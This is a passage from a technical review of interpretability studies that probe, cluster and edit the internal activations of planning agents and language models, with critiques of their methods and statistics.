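A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes activations for each one. A token's activations can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones. The probes read the activations of the last token, from which the model predicts what to write next. These activations came from the sixth layer from the end, which worked best of the three layers tried.

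Each probe had two layers. For facts about objects, the probe also received a vector representing a candidate object, such as "letter", and predicted whether the fact held for that object. Single-layer probes recovered most facts almost as well, but they did about ten points worse on the objects within reach and about four points worse on the containers to visit.

Some facts are easier to guess than others, so the study converts each probe's score x into a recovery rate:

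recovery rate = max(x − β, 0) / (1 − β) × 100%.

β is the score from guessing each label as often as it occurs. For most facts, x is an F1 score, which balances missed labels against false ones. For sets of objects, x counts only answers that get the whole set right.

The recovery rate is similar to the corrected score described earlier, but its baseline is guessing in proportion to frequency, which is less accurate than always giving the most common answer. In the ten-state example, guessing V\* in proportion to frequency is right 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, while always answering "2" is right 80% of the time. Measured by accuracy, a probe that always answers "2" would have a recovery rate of (0.80 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 37.5% without using the activations.

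### What the last token carried

These are the recovery rates for Llama2-13b on Gripper:

| Fact | Levels that include it | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container names | full state | 21.1 | 18.0 |
| Current contents of containers | full state, dynamics | 3.5 | 7.8 |
| Desired contents of containers | full state, dynamics | 11.1 | 10.5 |
| Objects to hold at the end | full state, dynamics | 6.6 | 6.3 |
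| Objects held now | full state, dynamics, Q\* | 32.0 | 29.2 |
| Agent's position | full state, dynamics, Q\* | 16.8 | 97.5 |
| Objects within reach | Q\* | 44.0 | 90.9 |
| Containers to visit | Q\* | 0.0 | 58.7 |
| Next object | Q\*, policy | 11.6 | 79.6 |
| Where the next object is | policy | 17.5 | 91.7 |

Before fine-tuning, the average recovery rate was between 14% and 21% at all four levels. After fine-tuning, it was 28% for facts in the full state, 30% for the dynamics-preserving level, 71% for the Q\*-preserving level and 86% for the policy-preserving level. The rise at the dynamics-preserving level comes almost entirely from better recovery of the agent's position, which the Q\* level also needs. Average recovery of the three facts that only the two finest levels need rose from 7% to 8%.

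The results for Cook followed the same pattern. By this measure, probes of the fine-tuned models' last-token activations recovered the agent's position over 99% of the time and the next object 69–77% of the time, but the current contents of the containers only 9–10% of the time. Li, Cao and Cheung conclude that models capable of the task mainly keep what their goal requires and leave out most of what they would need to predict how the world changes.

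The evidence is strongest for the policy-preserving level, because the probes recovered the next object and its direction well only after the model had learned to plan. It's weaker for the Q\*-preserving level, where the study counts "objects held now" as a success even though the recovery rate was 27% to 33% in all thirteen networks tested on Gripper, whether or not they could do the task. A probe that usually predicted "nothing" might do about as well, for the reason just given.

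The containers' names are a small exception to the overall pattern, with a recovery rate of 18% even though they affect neither reward nor dynamics. In Phi3-17b the rate was 40% before fine-tuning and 23% after. The model still needs the names to work out which container is where, because the text describes the contents of "Crate A" or "Basket B".

### Information held at earlier tokens

The low recovery of the containers' contents applies only to the last token. In another test, the researchers gave the probe the average activations wherever the text mentions an object, instead of a fixed vector for the word. From these alone, the probe recovered the containers' current contents at a rate of 95.7%. Adding the last token's activations lowered the rate to 93.3%.

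So the model still had most of this information available, because its last token can draw on the earlier ones. But an object's first mention can't reflect later moves, since information doesn't flow backwards through the text. Gripper problems need only two to six actions, so most objects probably hadn't moved, and these may account for much of the 95.7%.

The result for objects within reach needs the same caution. A probe given only the object's mentions scored 42.5%, and adding the last token raised this to 92.1%. Li, Cao and Cheung infer that the model combines its position with the objects' locations and then discards the locations. But the probe could have combined them instead. For example, if the last token encodes the agent's position as "container 2" and the mentions of a letter encode its location as "container 2", a two-layer probe can learn to check whether they match. The last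 token might then encode the agent's position but not which objects are nearby. Conditional probing could test this by including the agent's position in the baseline.

Later work suggests that language models do look up such facts when they need them. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) studied four newer models from the Gemma and Llama 3 families as they read stories in which the contents of boxes are swapped. To answer a question about a box, the models retrieved the object directly from where the text first mentioned it, while information about the boxes passed through several intermediate tokens. If RePlace agents do something similar, they may never gather the whole updated state in one place, and a probe of any single token would underestimate how much they retain.

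### Changing the task and the training data

Li, Cao and Cheung also checked whether the goal determines what the activations encode. An object's colour is irrelevant in Gripper, so they made a variant called ColorGripper, in which the goal specifies colours and the agent can paint an object within reach a different colour. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama2-13b on each version.

For the copy trained on Gripper, the recovery rate was zero both for objects' colours and for whether a nearby object was *not* a given colour, which the agent needs to know before painting. For the copy trained on ColorGripper, the rate was still only 1.9% for objects' colours but rose to 37.7% for whether a nearby object was not a given colour. Colour varied in both versions, unlike tense in the earlier experiment. The effect is modest and comes from a single model, but it fits the account in which the goal determines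 what is encoded, since the activations gained the fact needed to choose an action but very little about objects' colours in general.

In a second check, the researchers fine-tuned Llama3-8b on solutions padded with random legal moves, to see whether training data with more exploration would make the model encode more of the world.

| Level | Original solutions | Solutions with random moves |
|---|---|---|
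| Full state | 28.5 | 25.5 |
| Dynamics-preserving | 30.6 | 27.4 |
| Q\*-preserving | 73.0 | 63.3 |
| Policy-preserving | 87.8 | 72.1 |

Recovery fell at every level, whereas Baumgartner and colleagues' model formed a clear map after training on random walks. The models' different tasks could explain the contrast. Their model had to predict the next square, which requires knowing the layout. The RePlace model only had to write down actions, and it needs little more than the rules to imitate a random legal move. The walks also differed in length. The accuracy of Baumgartner and colleagues' model fell to 71% at around 11 steps before recovering. This may be where simple local rules stop working, and plans of a few steps might never get that far.

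No one seems to have repeated the level-by-level comparison on current models. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) comes close. It uses linear probes to look for the facts that make up a state in planning problems such as stacking blocks, and it tests whether models that plan well can tell valid actions from invalid ones. Adding the second test to RePlace would be useful, because a model can imitate good plans without being able to judge moves that appear in no good plan.

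Another approach is to remove information from the agent's input and see whether it still succeeds. Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, searched for short programs that update a compact record after each step and give it to an unchanged language model in place of the full history. In two text-based environments, this cut the model's average input by up to 71% in one and 57% in the other. Success rates differed from those with the full history by 1.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.8 to 5.3). They required only that success not fall much, so the agent may act differently with the record than with the full history. The results show which information this agent can succeed without, but not what its activations carry when it has the full history.

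### Decoding a map from GPT-OSS-20B

Arghal and colleagues studied GPT-OSS-20B, a more recent model that reasons in text before it acts. The model, which OpenAI released in 2025, moved one step at a time through square grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15. The researchers showed it the whole grid, with one token for each square, and told it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. They varied the density of the walls from 0 (open) to 1 (a maze without loops). They had first tried hiding part of the grid, but even a stronger model, GPT-5.1-Thinking, kept walking back and forth and entering known dead ends.

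When the whole grid was visible, the share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and goal, did not significantly change performance.

To decode a map, the researchers took activations from the last three tokens before the model began to reason, all formatting markers. They trained a probe to take these activations and the coordinates of one square, and label the square as agent, goal, wall, open or outside the grid. They then assembled the map from the probe's labels for every square. The main results use layer 15 and a probe with one hidden layer of 1,024 nodes.

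The probe labelled about 70% of squares correctly, and 75.7% on 11-by-11 grids. Some squares are easy to label. If the outer ring is always wall, as in the example in the model's instructions, 40 of the 121 squares on an 11-by-11 grid can be predicted from the grid's size alone. The study doesn't report how accurate a probe would be if given only the coordinates and the grid's size.

Across grid sizes, the probe found 83–99% of goal squares and 72–100% of agent squares, but it also gave those labels to several nearby squares. It found walls less reliably. Arghal and colleagues describe this as a coarse map that keeps approximate information about what matters for the task.

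Part of the blur probably comes from how the researchers trained the probe. Each grid has only one goal, so they repeated the rarer labels in the training data until all labels were equally common. A probe trained this way will label a square "goal" even when that square is fairly unlikely to be the goal, so it can mark a whole patch of squares.

A second measure avoids this problem by taking only the most probable square for the goal or the agent. This square was correct less often as grids grew, but the average error stayed below two steps, even on 15-by-15 grids. Always guessing the centre would give an average error of about 6.5 steps if positions were random within the outer wall, so the activations do carry rough positions.

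### Why the linear probe failed

The study's evidence for a non-linear code is the linear probe's 39.1% accuracy, against 75.7% for the non-linear one. But the linear probe could not have drawn the map from any code. Its score for "goal" has the form

score = w · h + ax + by + c,

where h is the list of activations and w, a, b and c are learned weights. The scores for the other labels have the same form. Within one grid h is the same for every square, so w · h adds the same amount everywhere. The activations can make "goal" more or less likely across the whole map, but they can't move it from one square to another.

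Even if two of the activations were exactly the goal's coordinates, a linear probe couldn't label the squares correctly, because no weighted sum can test whether a square's x and y match those coordinates. The labels for black and white discs in Othello posed the same problem. A fairer test would train a linear probe to predict the goal's coordinates directly from h.

The study's probes for distance to the goal do not have this problem, and the linear probe did about as well as the non-linear one. The linear probe's R² was 0.42 before reasoning and 0.47 after, compared with 0.40 and 0.36 for the non-linear probe. The non-linear probe had slightly lower average errors, at 3.16 steps against 3.40 before reasoning and 2.67 against 3.13 after. These results give little reason to think that the agent's spatial information is mainly non-linear.

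### Before and after reasoning

After the model had reasoned about its move, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60%, and the agent and goal became harder to find. To test whether information about upcoming actions replaced the map, Arghal and colleagues trained a small transformer to decode the next ten actions at once. With their best decoder, accuracy on the first action rose from 41.5% before reasoning to 66.5% after. For sequences of five or more actions, the activations from before reasoning worked better, although only 7.3% of the five-action predictions were completely correct.

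The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts what the activations encode from the general layout towards the next move. The rise in decoding accuracy for the first action supports this. The evidence for longer plans is weak, because the comparison is with random guessing, which gets five actions right 0.1% of the time. Agents often walk in straight lines. If this one repeated its last direction 70% of the time, a decoder with no information about the rest of the plan could predict the first action with 41.5% accuracy, repeat it, and get all five right about 10% of the time (0.415 × 0.7⁴).

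The 66.5% figure also gives a rough idea of how much these probes miss. By the end of its reasoning the model has nearly always chosen its next action, yet the decoder failed to recover it a third of the time. The model can retrieve the action from its earlier reasoning, so it doesn't need to store the action in the tokens the researchers probed. It may not need to store the grid there either, because the grid is still in the input after the map becomes harder to decode.

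On 7-by-7 grids, the researchers replaced activations with ones copied from a run in which the agent or goal was somewhere else. Doing this at a single layer never changed the chosen action in 456 attempts, even at the tokens that describe the grid. Doing it at all layers at once did change the action, either at the grid tokens or just before the answer.

### A wrong map or a wrong choice

An agent can make a bad move because it misreads the grid or because it chooses badly from a correct reading. To tell these apart, Arghal and colleagues computed the best moves twice, once on the true grid and once on the decoded map, using the most likely squares for the agent and goal. Suppose the true goal is to the right but the decoded one is to the left. They attribute the mistake to the agent's map if it moves left, but not if it moves away from both goals.

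| Wall density | Moves optimal on the true grid (%) | Moves optimal on the decoded map (%) | Mistakes that the decoded map explains (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 100.0 | 94.6 | – |
| 0.2 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 88.4 |
| 0.4 | 88.9 | 90.0 | 82.4 |
| 0.6 | 87.3 | 80.3 | 49.6 |
| 0.8 | 84.4 | 75.4 | 47.8 |
| 1.0 | 66.6 | 65.8 | 37.4 |

The decoded map explained an average of 57.9% of the mistakes across grid sizes. The researchers conclude that many failures come from inaccurate internal maps, and that those failures don't show that the agent lacks a goal.

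The decoded map may differ from the one the agent acted on. The true grid accounted for more of the agent's moves (87%) than the decoded map did (83%). Moves that were wrong on the decoded map were usually right on the true grid, in 87% of cases on the smallest grids and 61% on the largest. In those cases, the error was probably in the decoding.

Some mistakes would also look sensible on a wrong map by chance. In an open grid, two of the four directions usually lead towards the goal, so many bad moves would look sensible even on an unrelated map. A useful control would shift the agent and goal from their true positions by random errors of the same size as the probe's, then count how many mistakes would be optimal on those maps. The study instead allowed several candidate positions for the agent and goal. More of the moves then counted as optimal, but extra candidates give any move more chances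 to count as optimal.

Timing is also a problem, because the maps come from before the model reasoned and the moves came after. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) found that this gap can matter. Its agent had to track which files were locked, but was told only that a lock had changed, not its new state. Without reasoning, readouts of the locks became less reliable after such changes. When the researchers supplied reasoning written for a history with one lock different, the agent followed it, even when it conflicted with the agent's own history. GPT-OSS-20B could similarly correct a poor map while reasoning, or introduce a new error.

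### The useless key

Arghal and colleagues also added objects to the grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent always fetched the key and reached the goal. When they removed the door and left the key, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. It still reached the goal in 98.9% of these runs.

In another grid, two paths were equally short, and one had a useless key on it. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. The study doesn't report how often the agent took that path when the key was absent, so part of that rate could reflect a preference for the path itself.

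Without a door, a square with a key is equivalent to an empty one at every level of partition from dynamics-preserving down. The agent treated the two differently, though neither the goal nor the rules of the grid required it to. The researchers suspect that the model learned from games that keys are worth collecting. The instructions may have contributed, since they describe what keys do and tell the agent to fetch one if a door blocks its path. Testing the same grids without that passage would show how much it matters. The map probes had no label for keys, so these results concern only behaviour.

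### Omission and blur

In RePlace, the representation is coarse because whole variables are missing. The last token's activations encode the next object but little about what the other containers hold. In the grid world, the variables are present but imprecise, since the activations encode roughly where the goal is.

Measuring how much information activations keep can't show whether they leave out one feature or record another coarsely. Suppose an object is on one of 16 squares in a row and has one of four colours, with all combinations equally likely, so that describing it fully takes six bits. Activations that record the exact position but not the colour keep four bits, as do activations that record the colour and narrow the position to four neighbouring squares.

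A probe's errors distinguish a missing detail from a blurred one, even when its accuracy is the same for both. If colour is missing, a colour probe is right a quarter of the time, and its wrong answers are unrelated to the true colour. If position is blurred, a probe for the exact square is also right a quarter of the time, but it never misses by more than three squares. It could still tell the left half of the row from the right well.

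Leaving out a variable is harmless if the goal never depends on it, but whether blur is harmless varies from place to place. Moving the goal by one square in an open grid changes the length of the shortest path by one step, so the action-values barely change. In a maze, the next square may be on the far side of a wall and many steps away. An agent that kept only the detail its goal requires would therefore represent locations more precisely near walls and when it is close to the goal. Arghal and colleagues report localisation errors by grid size only, but their data could test this.

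Each study could easily miss the kind of coarseness that the other found. In RePlace, a probe's answer about a container's contents counts as correct only if it names exactly the objects inside, so activations that encoded each object's approximate location could score close to zero. The grid-world probes output only labels from a fixed list, so they can't show whether the agent has dropped details that aren't on it.

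## Measuring information and clustering in an agent's activations

A probe can detect only what a researcher thought to label. Two other kinds of measure describe a layer's activations as a whole. Mutual information estimates how much information the activations carry about something, such as the agent's belief, however the network encodes it. Clustering measures show how closely the activations gather into groups, and which division of situations those groups match. Researchers have used both to argue that successful agents discard information they don't need for their goal.

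### Estimating mutual information

The mutual information between activations h and a belief b is

I(h; b) = average of log [p(h, b) / (p(h) p(b))],

where p(h, b) is the probability of the two occurring together. This is the same reduction in uncertainty that defined "present" for wall colour, and it's zero if h and b are unrelated. Computing it directly requires the probabilities, which nobody has for dozens of continuous activations.

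Mutual information neural estimation, or MINE, instead trains a second network to score pairs. A real pair combines activations and a belief from the same moment, and a shuffled pair combines them from different moments. For any scoring function T,

I(h; b) ≥ (average of T over real pairs) − log (average of e^T over shuffled pairs).

Training adjusts T to make the right-hand side as large as possible. Suppose one activation copies the wall colour, and red and blue are equally likely. Half the shuffled pairs match by chance. If T is 1 for matches and −1 for mismatches, the right-hand side is 0.82 bits. More extreme scores bring the result closer to the true value of 1 bit. A T that ignores its input gives 0.

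The inequality holds for exact averages, but estimates from finite samples can violate it. A large scoring network can memorise the real pairs, giving each a score of 10 and every shuffled pair a score of 0. The formula then yields about 14 bits even if the activations and the belief are unrelated. Scoring pairs that the network was not trained on prevents this, but large amounts of information are still hard to measure. If the activations identified one of a million equally likely beliefs, only one shuffled pair in a million would match. A sample of 10,000 would probably contain no matches, which makes the second average too low and the estimate too high.

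A weak scoring network gives a valid lower bound on the information in an agent's activations, but that bound may be far below the true value. A higher estimate for one agent than another therefore doesn't prove that the first agent's activations carry more information.

### Recurrent agents and their beliefs

In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) used MINE on agents with memory. They trained recurrent networks, which pass a list of activations from each step to the next, to estimate action-values. They calculated the correct belief from each environment's rules and never gave it to the networks.

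In the T-Maze, a sign at the start of a corridor shows whether the treasure is up or down at the far end. After that, the agent sees only "corridor" until it reaches the junction, so it has to remember the sign. Reaching the treasure gives a reward of 4, and bumping into a wall gives −0.1. In one version, each move has a 30% chance of going in a random direction. In Mountain Hike, the agent crosses rough terrain towards a peak and senses only a noisy measurement of its altitude. In a harder version, it also starts facing one of four directions and can't observe which.

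The researchers compared five types of recurrent network, which differ in how they update their memory. The table gives the linear correlation between estimated information about the belief and total reward.

| Environment | All types | LSTM | GRU | BRC | nBRC | MGU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-Maze, length 50 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| T-Maze, length 100 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
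| T-Maze, length 50, random moves | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Mountain Hike | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Mountain Hike, unknown direction | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.30 |

Rank correlations are similar overall, except in the basic Mountain Hike, where the correlation falls to 0.30 across all types and to 0.14 for the GRU.

These coefficients pool measurements from different stages of training. Reward and information both rise as training goes on, so they would correlate even if neither affected the other.

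The T-Maze without random moves also provides a check on the estimator. A corridor of length 50 has 102 possible states before the end, counting both positions of the treasure. An agent that walks straight through visits them equally often, so its activations can carry at most log₂ 102 = 6.67 bits about the belief. The best estimates were around 6.5. For length 100, the limit is 7.66 and the best estimates were around 7.0. Lambrechts and colleagues calculated the estimates from the same 10,000 pairs that trained the scoring network, which risks overestimation, but no estimate here exceeded the limit. The Mountain Hike has no known limit to check against.

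No network with less than 5 bits earned the maximum reward in the shorter maze, but an agent needs only 1.14 bits to reach the treasure, one for the sign and 0.14 for whether it's at the junction. Almost all the rest of the 5 bits is its position along the corridor, which doesn't affect the best action but does affect the value. With a discount factor of 0.98, the treasure is worth 4 × 0.98⁵⁰ = 1.46 from the start and 4 at the end. Counting steps therefore helps a network learn action-values.

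The threshold also depends on where the agents went. An agent that never leaves the first ten squares meets only 20 states, so its activations can't carry more than 4.3 bits about the belief, however good its memory. Lambrechts and colleagues controlled for behaviour in the GRU by measuring information while the agent moved at random. The estimate still rose during training, so the network's memory improved. They didn't repeat this for the other four network types, so differences between types may partly reflect where each agent went.

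### Adding variables that don't matter

The same study added one or four irrelevant variables to two of these environments, the length-50 T-Maze without random moves and the basic Mountain Hike. Each variable wandered at random, and the agent received a noisy reading of it at every step. During training, information about the maze or mountain generally rose while information about the irrelevant variables fell. Both trends continued in the T-Maze long after the agent had found the best policy.

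The pattern held for all five types of network in the Mountain Hike. The BRC was an exception in the T-Maze, where its information about irrelevant variables didn't fall, even when there was only one. With four irrelevant variables, its information about the maze didn't rise either, and neither the BRC nor the LSTM reached near-maximum reward.

Lambrechts and colleagues conclude that the networks focus on the relevant part of the belief. The trend supports this, but a lot of irrelevant information remained. When four irrelevant variables were added to the T-Maze, the GRU still carried more bits about them than about the maze after learning to play optimally, because there is far more to record about four wandering variables than about 102 states.

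Some of that information may require no memory. After a few steps, the best estimate of such a variable is about 0.62 times the latest reading plus 0.38 times the previous estimate, so a network that only passes on the latest reading still carries considerable information about the belief. Conditional probing, with the latest reading as the baseline, would measure how much information the activations carry beyond that reading.

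The fall in the estimates also doesn't show whether the agents erased the irrelevant signals or only shrank them. Multiplying an activation by 0.001 leaves its true mutual information unchanged, because the scaling can be reversed, but a scoring network may no longer detect it. Shrinking the signals would still weaken their effect on later layers, unless those layers' weights grew to compensate.

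A high estimate doesn't show what form the belief takes in the activations either. *Echo of Bayes* (2025) trained probes to reconstruct the belief itself. In two environments, probes applied to the memories of trained recurrent networks recovered probability distributions that closely matched the correct ones. This is more specific than a number of bits, though it needs the same controls as any other probe. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020) found supporting evidence in behaviour. Recurrent networks trained across many related tasks came to behave almost exactly like agents that update their beliefs correctly.

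### Measuring clusters

Suppose we sort activations into groups by some label, such as the action the agent takes. The within-group variation σ² is the average squared distance between a group's activations and their mean μ. The between-group variation is the squared distance between the means of two groups. Their ratio is the class-distance normalised variance,

CDNV = (σ₁² + σ₂²) / (2‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²),

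averaged over all pairs of groups. At a CDNV of 1, groups of equal spread have as much variance inside them as squared distance between them. At 0, every group has shrunk to a point.

In 2020, Papyan and colleagues described an extreme form of clustering in image classifiers, which they called neural collapse. Late in training, each class's activations converge on their mean, and the class means end up at equal distances from the overall centre and at equal angles to each other. Two further measures show how far the means are from this arrangement. STDNorm is the standard deviation of the distances divided by their average, and STDAngle is the standard deviation of the cosines of the angles. In full neural collapse, STDNorm, STDAngle and CDNV are all zero.

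In *Control-Oriented Clustering of Visual Latent Representation*, Qi, Yin and Yang (2025) looked for the same pattern in networks that learn to act by imitating an expert. Their simplest case is a car that must stop at a given point as quickly as possible. The best action is always full throttle, full brake or, once the car has arrived, nothing. They trained a small network on 15,000 examples. Before training, the angles between the three group means were 177°, 7° and 176°. After training, all three were within about 15° of 120°, the angle at which the means would be evenly spaced.

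Qi and colleagues next trained a network to land a spacecraft in the game Lunar Lander from images, using 500 demonstrations by another agent. The game has four actions: fire the left, right or main engine, or do nothing. As training went on, the image encoder's activations for each action clustered more tightly, and all three measures fell. They describe the measures as approaching zero, but they plotted the CDNV on a scale reaching 60. A value well above 1 looks close to zero on that scale, even though groups with that value would still be very spread out.

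### Clusters by goal in a pushing task

A robot that pushes an object moves continuously, so there's no ready list of actions to sort by. In the main experiment, a network learned from 500 human demonstrations to push a T-shaped block into a target position. An encoder turned images into activations, and a decoder turned those into movements. Qi and colleagues tried two ways of sorting the activations:

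- **By movement:** they ran a standard clustering algorithm on the expert's movements, which gave five groups. CDNV rose during training.
- **By relative pose:** they used the target's position and rotation relative to the block. Taking only the signs of the two position coordinates and the angle gives eight groups, such as "push southwest and rotate anticlockwise". All three measures fell.

This suggests that the encoder organises images by what needs to happen to the block rather than by the robot's exact movements. Sorting images by how the block moved over the next stretch of the demonstration gave similar results, though with a higher CDNV. The researchers also retrained one network on five versions of the task in turn, with different shapes, colours and distracting objects. Each time, clustering tightened for the new version and either loosened or stopped improving for the old one.

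The network itself may not divide poses into these eight groups. A layer that copies the three pose coordinates has no clusters if every pose between −1 and 1 is equally likely, yet sorting its activations into the eight groups gives a CDNV of 0.17 and an STDNorm of zero. Only STDAngle, at 0.47, shows that the eight means aren't arranged as neural collapse predicts. Falling CDNV and STDNorm are therefore consistent with a smooth map of the block's pose.

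Dividing the poses more finely helps distinguish these possibilities. With 64 groups, the CDNV of the smooth map falls to about 0.06. If the layer had collapsed almost to eight points, groups within the same octant would have nearly identical means, and even slight variation around them would make CDNV very large. Qi and colleagues found that clustering still emerged with 64 and 216 groups, though slightly more weakly, and that CDNV sometimes rose again later in training. The encoder had therefore not reduced each octant to a single point. It probably kept finer information about the pose, as expected, since the robot has to line up a block precisely.

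Clustering also appeared in agents that performed badly. The best network covered about 70% of the target with the block. Replacing its decoder with an older type reduced coverage to about 30% or less, depending on the encoder, but the encoder's activations still formed similar clusters. An encoder can therefore organise images by the goal even when the agent fails to reach it.

### Training a network to form clusters

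With only 100 demonstrations, both clustering and performance were weaker. Qi and colleagues therefore trained the encoder for 50 rounds to minimise the three clustering measures, then trained the whole network on the demonstrations for another 50. The baseline spent all 100 rounds on the demonstrations. These are the shares of the target covered, using blocks shaped like four letters:

| Training | R | O | B | T |
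|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Clusters by pose relative to target | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Clusters by how the block moves next | 0.38 | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.35 |

The gains were smaller with a different encoder, DINOv2, and almost zero for the letter B. On a real robot with 100 demonstrations, the method succeeded in 8 of 10 trials and the baseline in 5. With 50 demonstrations, the method succeeded in 4 and the baseline in 2. With 200 demonstrations and a cluttered table, the method succeeded in 9 and the baseline in 6.

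Pretraining for clusters clearly helped, but the clusters may not be the reason. The researchers had to use the block's true pose to sort the images into groups, and the baseline never received that information. An encoder trained to predict the pose directly would have had the same extra information without being trained to cluster. If it did as well, the pose labels would explain the gain, while a worse result would make a stronger case that discarding variation within groups is useful in itself.

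### Clusters in video games

In *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, Zhang, Lieffers and colleagues (2024) looked for clusters without choosing labels first. They trained agents on four Procgen games and added a module that compresses each agent's activations to two numbers and sorts them into eight groups. The groups were easy to describe. One group in Ninja, for example, contained moments when the agent was about to jump to a higher ledge. Fifteen people watched clips from each group and rated how consistently the clips showed the same skill. Average scores in three games were between 4.1 and 4.3 out of 5.

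Zhang and colleagues' own comparison casts doubt on their view that agents form these clusters naturally. A standard agent's activations in the game CoinRun showed no clear clusters when plotted in two dimensions. Clear clusters appeared only with the module, which trained together with the agent, made clusters denser and fed each situation's group back into the policy. The researchers also chose the number of groups themselves. Agents scored about as well with the module as without it, so they didn't need clear clusters to play well.

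One test showed that a group's label can be misleading. In Jumper, the agent looks for carrots using a radar in the corner of the screen. One group seemed to contain moments when the agent was touching a carrot below it. When the researchers edited a carrot out of one image, the image stayed in the same group, so the group seems to depend on the radar reading. They tested only one image, but the check is easy to repeat.

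### Fine detail inside tight clusters

Tight clusters can look like proof that a network has discarded everything except the group, but a simple example shows why they aren't. Suppose a layer has two activations. One is 1 if the agent is about to step right and −1 if it's about to step left. The other is 0.1 between red walls and −0.1 between blue ones, with the two colours equally common in each group. Sorted by action, the groups have a variance of 0.01 and their means are 2 apart, so

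CDNV = (0.01 + 0.01) / (2 × 4) = 0.0025.

By this measure the layer has almost completely collapsed into two points. Yet a linear probe can read the wall colour perfectly from the sign of the second activation, and the layer carries a full bit about colour. Making the second activation ten times smaller would reduce CDNV by a factor of 100 without removing any of that information. The information is lost only if the variation within groups is exactly zero or too small to distinguish from noise.

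CDNV measures how large a distinction is compared with others in the same layer. This is useful because a later layer with ordinary weights will respond mainly to the large differences. But when CDNV is low, a researcher should probe within each group before concluding that the network has lost the detail. Rescaling every activation to the same spread first makes the probe less likely to miss a small signal.

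### Robots that benefit from less information, and from more

Two later studies of robots seem to disagree about whether discarding detail helps. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Latent Redundancy in Behavior Cloning*, trained robots to imitate demonstrations while penalising them for the information they kept. Separate encoders process the camera images, the robot's own joint readings and any written instructions, and the network joins the results into one list, X. A further stage compresses X into a representation Z, from which the network computes the action. Training minimises

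β × I(X; Z) + squared error in the action,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. This is close to the rate-distortion tradeoff that Abel applied to partitions. Bai and colleagues report consistent improvements on two sets of simulated tasks, CortexBench and LIBERO, with several types of network.

The penalty covers useful information as well as surplus. Since Z depends only on X, we can split it, with A as the expert's action:

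I(X; Z) = I(A; Z) + I(X; Z | A).

In the five-square corridor, a Z that records the square and the colour carries 3 bits, of which 0.81 concern the best action and 2.19 are surplus. The agent can lose the surplus without making mistakes, but not the rest, so a moderate penalty should mostly affect the surplus.

It's less certain that the penalty removed information. Bai and colleagues estimate I(X; Z) with MINE, which gives a lower bound, and reducing a lower bound doesn't necessarily reduce the true value. The agent's network can also reduce the penalty by encoding information in a form that MINE's scoring network doesn't detect. The improvements are evidence that this training method helps, but showing that Z contains less information about X would take a separate test, such as training new probes on Z.

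Dong, Tokmakov and colleagues (2026) found in *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance* that image encoders that kept more information about a scene tended to give better control. They compared nine pretrained encoders, including some built for classifying photographs, one for robotics and one for generating images. They used linear probes on each encoder to predict nearly everything the simulator records about a scene: every object's position, orientation, size and material, as well as the lighting, the robot's joint angles and the position of its gripper. They scaled the results for each property from 0 for the worst encoder to 1 for the best, then averaged each encoder's results across properties.

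They then trained robot policies on top of each encoder, with 50 demonstrations per task, in three simulators with 50, 24 and 10 tasks. Encoders with higher probe scores strongly tended to produce more successful policies. The probe score predicted success better than earlier measures, such as how well an encoder separates objects from their background or estimates depth. The simulated scores also predicted how well the encoders performed in two tasks on a real robot arm.

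The two findings are compatible, partly because they concern different stages of a network. An encoder comes first and serves every task in the set, so it must keep whatever any of them requires. Z comes just before the action, when the network already has its instructions and needs only what matters for the current task. A robot could benefit from an encoder that records every object's position and a later stage that keeps only the position of the cup it has to lift.

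They also mean different things by "detail". Dong and colleagues count properties of the scene, most of which clearly matter for handling things, such as where the objects and gripper are. An encoder could score highly while discarding most of what else is in an image, including shadows, textures and camera noise. Because the score is an average, the correlation doesn't show that recording the lighting or an object's material helps. Those properties might be easier to read from good encoders simply because most things are.

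One could connect the two results by training Dong and colleagues' probes on Bai and colleagues' Z, with and without the penalty. If the penalty works as intended, lighting should become harder to read from Z before object positions do, and the positions of objects not involved in the current task should become harder to read before those of objects that are.

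## Changing internal features to see whether the agent uses them

In the toy network for the five-square corridor, a probe can read wall colour perfectly from the activation c, although colour has no effect on the agent's steps. A better probe wouldn't reveal that the agent ignores colour, because probes measure the activations and not what later layers do with them. Researchers test whether an agent uses a feature by changing the activations partway through the network's computation and checking whether the agent acts differently.

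### Adding, erasing and swapping

The simplest edit adds a direction. If a probe scores "red" with the weighted sum u · h, where h is the list of activations and u the list of weights, the edit is

h′ = h + αu,

where α sets its strength. If the agent uses colour in the form the probe reads, it should now act as if the walls were redder. The toy network scores "right" as 1 − 2w and "left" as 0, where w is 1 if there is an end wall on the right. On square 2, adding 1 to w makes the agent turn round, but adding 1 to c has no effect.

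Any large change might disrupt a network, so researchers compare editing a feature with making an equally large change in a random direction. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) uses this control with agents whose environment contains a hidden automaton, a simple machine that moves between states by fixed rules. The paper also checks whether the agent's action changes as those rules predict, which is a stricter test than whether it changes at all.

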